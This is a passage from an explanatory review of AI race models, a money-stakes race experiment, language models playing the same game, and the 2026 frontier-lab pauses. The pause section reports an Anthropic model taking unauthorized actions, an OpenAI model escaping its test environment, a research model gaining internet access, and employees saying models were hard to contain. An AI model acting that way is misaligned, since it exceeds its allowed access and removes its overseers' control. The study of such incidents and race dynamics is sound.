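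In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain because a firm that develops a stronger model in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety, with the other figures as before. Firms can then sustain a safe pace only if a secret racer cannot raise its profits by more than about 84% before its rival's response reaches the market. Outside evaluators who report on a company's internal models would shorten the rival's delay in responding.

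The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge how fierce the competition is. Firms that can react to what they see have a reason to take precautions, since a rival will notice and can respond if they don't.

Being able to react to a rival doesn't guarantee safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, this problem disappears, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop soon afterwards.

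### How much of the danger comes from the contest itself?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition for commercial leadership increases the risk of catastrophe. In the paper's model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps its own business, and one also wins a commercial prize, which a laboratory is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

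Laboratories that slow down give safety research more time. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, before a laboratory will accept it. A common rule for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value, would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires about 8.3 points, for three reasons:

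- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25 points, because the laboratory prefers to receive its earnings sooner.
- **Shared hazard** accounts for 0.5 points, because the laboratory ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two.
- **The contest** accounts for the remaining 7.5 points, because a month's lead improves its chance of winning the prize.

The main scenario assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe when the laboratories race. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the shared-hazard problem, or both.

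| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each laboratory ignores the others' losses | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the laboratories already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. Gan reports an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is then 44%, so the contest is no longer the larger influence.

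These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. Discounting and shared hazard explain little of that choice, so the contest must account for the rest. The calculation therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be if the scenario were correct.

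Varying the prize avoids part of this difficulty, because Gan then keeps the contest's sensitivity to an early lead fixed.

| Contested prize as a share of the industry's final value | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 81% |

The prize is worth as much as each laboratory's own business in the top row and nine times as much in the bottom row. If the prize and the businesses grew in proportion, the risk would not change, because a catastrophe would destroy correspondingly more.

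The risk also rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the laboratories offset some of the extra safety by developing faster. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

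Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings, because none could then get ahead. The result holds only if they publish everything immediately, and it does not account for foreign rivals who could use the findings without slowing down themselves.

### What the results assume about the prize

The models' results differ on whether a larger prize matters, mainly because the models treat losses differently. The table separates a prize that grows while the players' shares stay the same from one that goes more heavily to the winner.

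| Model | Larger prize, shared in the same proportions | More of the prize goes to the winner | Worse disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | More racing, up to a limit | More racing | Less racing |
| Armstrong and colleagues | More risk, through higher enmity | More risk | Less risk, through lower enmity |
| Tan | Earlier deployment | Earlier deployment | No effect if all systems are equally safe |
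| Roussel and colleagues | More racing | More racing | Less racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | No effect | Racing can persist at higher risk | Firms lose only their profits |
| Gan | No effect | More risk | Laboratories lose only their own value |

A larger prize encourages racing when the other things at stake, such as the harm from a disaster or the cost of deployment, stay the same, because they matter less by comparison. It has no effect when a disaster destroys only the prize. A fixed harm seems more realistic for the people who run a laboratory, since they would lose their lives as well as their profits. For a company that answers only to its shareholders, it may be more realistic to assume that a disaster destroys only its earnings.

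In all of the models, a race becomes more dangerous when winning matters more relative to losing. Two researchers who expect equally large benefits from AI can therefore have very different incentives to race. A researcher who expects cures that spread to everyone gains little by winning, so larger benefits mainly mean having more to lose from a catastrophe. If a researcher instead expects the winner to control the world's economy or governments, not winning means losing almost the whole prize.

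Competitors' tolerance for risk depends on how much better they believe winning would be than losing, and none of these papers measures that belief. A single success could bring both shared and private benefits. Suppose AI would be worth 980 to everyone through better medicine and abundance, and the winner would gain another 20 in profit and prestige. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory with a careful rival would accept only a 0.5% risk to go faster. If it thought its rival would keep the medicine and abundance from everyone else, it would accept 26%.

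## What do race experiments and the laboratories' conduct show?

The race models assume that competitors work out which option has the highest payoff and choose it, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money and recorded how often they took the dangerous option.

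### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. They paired participants and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be last.

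Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

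The table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from these rules, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose it earn slightly more than two who both avoid it. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose one option for the whole race does better by matching the rival's choice, as in the two-laboratory race at intermediate risks.

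Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round out of nine wins the whole prize, and the risk of a setback is then only 10% even if the maximum risk is 90%. Some Unsafe play is therefore sensible at every risk level and does not show that a player is reckless.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% group later. The drop from 64% to 56% was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but 69% of participants in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality,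 age, sex and attitude to risk.

People with a fixed tolerance for risk would have chosen Unsafe less often as the maximum risk of a setback rose. A winner who has chosen Unsafe in 56% of rounds runs a 34% risk of a setback if the maximum is 60%, and a 50% risk if it is 90%. To keep the risk at 34% under the higher maximum, players would have had to choose Unsafe in only 37% of rounds. Perhaps they had no definite limit on the risk they would accept, or £2 was too little to make them think about one.

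Individual attitudes to risk did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. A single choice between small sums is a rough measure of attitude to risk, but the result is a reason not to predict how people will behave in a race from their gambling choices alone.

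The rival's behaviour mattered more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round than if the rival had chosen Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind makes people take risks, but the evidence for this is mixed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a result that was only just significant. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. Neither analysis was part of the original plan, so both findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

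### What the experiment could not test

The prize was 100 units in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether people accept more risk for a larger prize. The closest evidence comes from older contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, in which people often took bigger risks when more of the reward went to the winner. That supports the race models' emphasis on the winner's margin, though the effect varied with the contest's rules.

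Raising only the prize in this game would not be a good test. Against a rival who always plays Safe, always playing Unsafe earns more than always playing Safe as long as the maximum risk is below 51%. If the prize were 1,000 units instead of 100, that limit would be 50%. The limit barely changes because a setback destroys only what the player has gained in the race, as in the models of firms that care only about profit.

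The result would be different if players started with something to lose. If each began with 100 units that a setback would also wipe out, the limit would be 28% for a prize of 100 and 46% for a prize of 1,000. Such an experiment could test whether people's choices shift by the calculated amount.

A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had no part in the decision. Participants might have played Safe more often if their choices had endangered the other player's money. But shared danger also makes restraint less useful, as in Tan's model, because a careful player can still lose everything if a rival is reckless. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

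### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their play with that of the 340 people. Each model played against copies of itself at all three risk levels, which produced 60 records of play per model. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

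| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Each model played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 record they examined fell into two, and in both of these each side chose Safe in the first round. A model whose average is close to the human one can still play differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, yet about half of its records fitted none of the common patterns.

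The best predictor of the next move also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the assigned level of risk, which had made little difference to people.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players in which they described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. When leading, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6% of the time with the most cautious descriptions and 63% with the boldest. This shows that the model can act out a described attitude, but not that it has a risk tolerance of its own.

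It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected earnings. Larger models may do better, but a model that cannot calculate its potential gain is not weighing that gain against the danger, even if its moves look cautious.

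The models in this study had no money to win or lose, and the study also kept the prize at 100 units. Neither experiment therefore tests whether a larger expected payoff leads people to take greater risks.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have far more at stake than £2, and two of the leading ones slowed parts of their work in 2026.

| When | Company | What it paused | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
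| Summer | Anthropic | Some tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, and some riskier training for several weeks | Three incidents that it disclosed in July |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models, for two weeks | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
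| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

The first three pauses followed accidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the first, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes the second, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the third. An accident is evidence that the danger is greater than people thought, so a company may pause because its estimate of the danger has risen, even if its tolerance for risk has not changed. It may also need time to find out what went wrong.

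Outside pressure may also have contributed to the summer pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of an open letter. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says the company decided that these models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

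The delay may do much less to slow dangerous AI than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimated effect of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Bostrom's timing model can be used to estimate roughly what such a delay could achieve. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, six extra weeks lower it by about 0.24 percentage points, and two and a half days by less than 0.02. These figures leave out the main purpose of the delay, which was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment before training began. If that work succeeds, it could matter more than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

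### Slowing down alone or together

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps to it while AI is increasingly speeding up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, doing so delays the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

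Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is asking lawmakers to make everyone wait at least four times as long as it has chosen to wait alone. A likely reason is that waiting alone gives rivals time to get ahead, though Anthropic also describes its own shorter wait as an experiment. The size of the danger cannot explain the difference, since the same company is judging the same danger in both cases.

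OpenAI's proposal in November also depends on rivals. Early in the last week of November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, laboratories would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

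A laboratory can support such limits even if its tolerance for risk has not fallen. In the two-laboratory race with a 20% risk, each laboratory does best by matching the other, so an agreement they both trust would be enough to slow them both.

Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This preference only ranks the present above disaster, which the break-even formula already assumes. It doesn't set a limit on risk, because someone could hold it and still accept a 1% or even a 50% chance of losing control.

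### Doubts inside the laboratories

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said recent models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

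The report does not show what share of employees have these doubts, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. It also does not show how much risk the employees would accept.

Staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company that gave up sales this way could still use the model to build the next one, so it would not necessarily lose its lead in research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even when this was costly. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

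Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety. If they are right, executives may accept more danger than their staff because they have more to gain from winning. Mills also reports that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If so, executives are underestimating the danger, regardless of how much they would tolerate.

### How much a pause reveals

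A pause shows that a company thought the benefits of stopping outweighed the losses, so what we can infer from it depends on the size of both. Gan calculates that a racing laboratory would require a hazard reduction of 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. At that rate, losing six weeks would require a reduction of more than 11 points, but losing two and a half days would require only about 0.7. Anthropic's delay could therefore be a large or small sacrifice for safety, depending on how far it sets the company back. We can't determine this from the AI Futures Project's estimate, because it concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the company's next product may be delayed by more than that.

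Stopping has some benefits unrelated to catastrophe. A stolen model or another escape would be expensive and embarrassing even if it harmed few people. Companies may also want to influence the law. Lotz noted that Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as calls for new restrictions on AI were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A voluntary delay then could reassure investors, customers and lawmakers. A company with little fear of extinction would have had some of the same incentives, though this doesn't show that Amodei's stated reasons were insincere.

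Anthropic's earlier conduct was mixed. The Next Web recounts that in roughly the first half of 2026, the company weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown, and then released the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances compel its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. Conclusions about its tolerance for risk could therefore differ widely depending on which decision is examined.

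The dispute between Amodei and Lifland shows how people can disagree about how far to slow AI development even if they tolerate the same level of risk. Both want development to slow down, but Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He thinks that making the risks very small, as Amodei hopes to, would take many years of slower progress and probably such an agreement. If Amodei agreed with Lifland about how long the safety work will take, he might want a much longer delay while accepting the same level of risk.

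The 2026 pauses count against the idea that people who hope for a transformed world will always press ahead. Amodei delayed his company's next model even though no accident had forced him to, which fits the timing models' case for waiting. But the leaders of both companies have very high hopes, so the pauses can't be compared with the conduct of a less hopeful laboratory. A less hopeful laboratory with the same estimate of the danger and the same rivals might have paused for longer, or not at all.
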